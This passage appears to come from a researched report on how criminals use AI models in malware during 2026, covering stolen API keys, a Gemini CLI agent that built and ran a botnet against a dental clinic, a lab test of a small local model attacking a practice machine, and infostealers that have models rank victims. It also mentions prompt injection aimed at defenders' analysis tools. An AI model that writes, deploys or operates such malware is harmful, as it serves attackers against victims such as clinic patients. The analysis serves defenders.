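An AI provider may not be able to stop NIK C2's queries by cancelling the attacker's key, because if the attacker supplies no key, the malware can use one it finds on the victim's computer. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, explains that OpenAI would then bill the victim, and its records would show the victim's key. Cancelling that key would stop the attacker's queries but might also break the victim's software. A company can limit the damage by checking its AI bills for requests it did not make and replacing any key that was on an infected computer.

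### An AI agent that worked for the attacker

The criminal known as bandcampro, whose botnet was eight computers at a dental clinic, relied on AI more heavily than the attackers behind any of these programs. But his malware was not AI-driven, because his AI agent, Gemini CLI, ran on his end rather than on the infected computers.

TrendAI, which reported the case in July 2026, studied records of more than 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April. The researchers credited the agent with all of the programming, 80% of the system's design and 90% of the debugging, according to Help Net Security. When the attacker had to move to another server, the agent set it up in six minutes and dealt with several errors on its own. He also gained access to the clinic's patient management database.

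The agent also ran the botnet from day to day. In examples from TrendAI's research, which Trend Micro published, the attacker typed requests in Russian and the agent turned them into commands for the infected computers. He could ask, for instance, which machines were online or what files one of them held.

This case, which had confirmed victims and a capable model, is better evidence of how criminals already use AI than anything in the table above. Mandiant (2026) likewise reported in September that attackers had moved from asking chatbots for help to handing multi-stage operations to AI agents.

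The location of the model also matters to defenders. His conversations with Gemini never passed through the clinic's network, so monitoring AI traffic there would not have exposed the agent. The clinic could still have detected the program on its computers and their regular contact with his server. Google could have cut off his access to the agent, but anyone who could operate that server would still have controlled the infected computers.

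### A small model in a laboratory

Malware that contained its own AI model would not need an AI provider and would leave no records with one. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Virginia reported testing whether a small model could make the necessary decisions. Their model had 8 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and ran on ordinary computer hardware without a cloud service.

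The researchers ran the model and a supporting program, the controller, on the attacker's side of an isolated laboratory network. They did not build malware. The target was a practice machine deliberately built with weaknesses for security students to exploit.

Each run began with a scan that listed the services running on the target. The controller ranked them by how promising they looked, and the model proposed an action and gave a reason for it. The controller checked the proposal, carried it out if it was allowed, and returned the result so that the model could try again. This continued until the model gained control through the service being tried or used up its attempts. A task counted as complete only with proof of control, so useful partial progress received no credit.

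Over three runs, the model attempted 55 tasks and completed six, or 10.9%. It succeeded on the same two services in every run and failed on all the others. For both services, the scan results already contained most of the answer, and the model only had to take one obvious step.

The model did badly when it had to work out the next step on its own. It invented commands, chose tools that did not suit the service, and sometimes treated a failure as progress. After the controller reported that an approach had failed, the model often tried the same thing again in slightly different words.

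The model may have contributed little even to the six successes. The controller had already ranked one of the two services highest, and You and colleagues did not test simple programmed rules in place of the model. They acknowledge that such rules might have done as well on both services. Instructions for attacking this practice machine are also widely available online, so the model may have reproduced them from its training data. The researchers tested only one model on one target, and larger or newer models could do much better.

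You et al. argue that a one-in-ten success rate could still be dangerous because software costs almost nothing to run again. But the successes were not random, and running the model again on the same machine would probably have produced the same two. Repetition would help an attacker who tried many different computers, some with equally obvious weaknesses, but an ordinary program can also look for those weaknesses.

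#### What defenders could see

The controller easily detected the model's mistakes, which included repeated commands, dead ends and actions that the controller had to block. You and colleagues suggest that security software should look at sequences of actions, because a model may use different commands each time but still try one tool after another. They did not test any security product, so it is unknown how well this would work on a busy office computer. A better model would also make fewer of these mistakes.

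The model itself would be hard to hide. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, it would take up about 4 gigabytes. That is more than 200 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM, which relies on remote models and takes up only 16.4 megabytes. Running the model would also slow down many computers. The experiment did not measure this slowdown because the model was not running on the victim's machine.

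### How much of the forecast has come true?

Check Point's prediction that models would help to choose victims has the most support. In July 2026 the security company Varonis described Dolphin X, a subscription malware kit advertised on a criminal forum. Its seller promises an AI feature that studies how each victim uses the computer. The feature is also supposed to email the attacker a ranked list of victims every morning, according to UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you*. The ranking takes place on the attacker's side, much as Check Point had suggested. But Gridinsoft's *Dolphin X Stealer Uses AI to Rank High-Value Victims* points out that nobody has established whether every advertised function works, or how many computers the malware has infected.

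VOLTA, which Cisco Talos described in autumn 2026, comes closer to AI-driven malware. It steals passwords, payment cards and personal information, then sends a summary to a commercial model, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money, as Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) explains. The malware appears to be for sale to other criminals. According to The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?*, it is unclear whether anyone has used it.

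VOLTA steals everything it can before it queries the model for advice, so the model does not control what the malware takes. The advice saves the criminal time but does not make the theft harder to detect. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports that VOLTA still sends the stolen information to the attacker even when it has no API key and cannot use the model. Check Point had predicted that malware would use models to pick out a few valuable files and steal only those, but none of the programs described here does that.

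None of them uses a model to check whether it is running on an analysis system either. Help Net Security reports a related trick, in which malware contains text intended to mislead the AI tools that defenders use to examine it. This is prompt injection rather than malware querying a model for advice.

Check Point was right that attackers would prefer remote models. PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTFLUX, CLOSEDQUORUM, RatHat, NIK C2 and VOLTA all use them. The two examples that use local models, PROMPTLOCK and the Virginia experiment, came from researchers.

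AI-driven malware has not been widely adopted so far. About a year after LAMEHUG was discovered, Fetterman reviewed the field and found only about nine named families, some of them research projects. According to TechSpot, he had expected a boom. His team's search tool, CAIRN, then found about 20 more examples. These are counts of programs, not infections, so one successful family could matter more than all the others together. But the low counts suggest that "largely experimental" was still a fair description of most AI-driven malware in September 2026, with PROMPTSTEAL as the clearest exception.

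#### Did any of it use the relay?

None of these programs is known to have used the February relay. PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTFLUX, CLOSEDQUORUM, NIK C2 and VOLTA reach their models through APIs, not a public chat page. RatHat's connection to its AI assistant is less clear, but no report describes the assistant fetching orders from a web page.

The search methods could have missed some cases. CAIRN looks for traces such as the addresses of AI companies' APIs, which malware using a public chat page would not need. But it also looks for text written for a model, which malware using the relay would probably contain, so it had a reasonable chance of finding such malware.

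Criminals have found another way to avoid using keys that can be traced to them, without anonymous access. NIK C2 can send its questions using a key stolen from the victim, so OpenAI bills the victim and the attacker doesn't appear in its billing records. This works only if the victim has a key to steal, but more companies will have one as they build AI into their own software.
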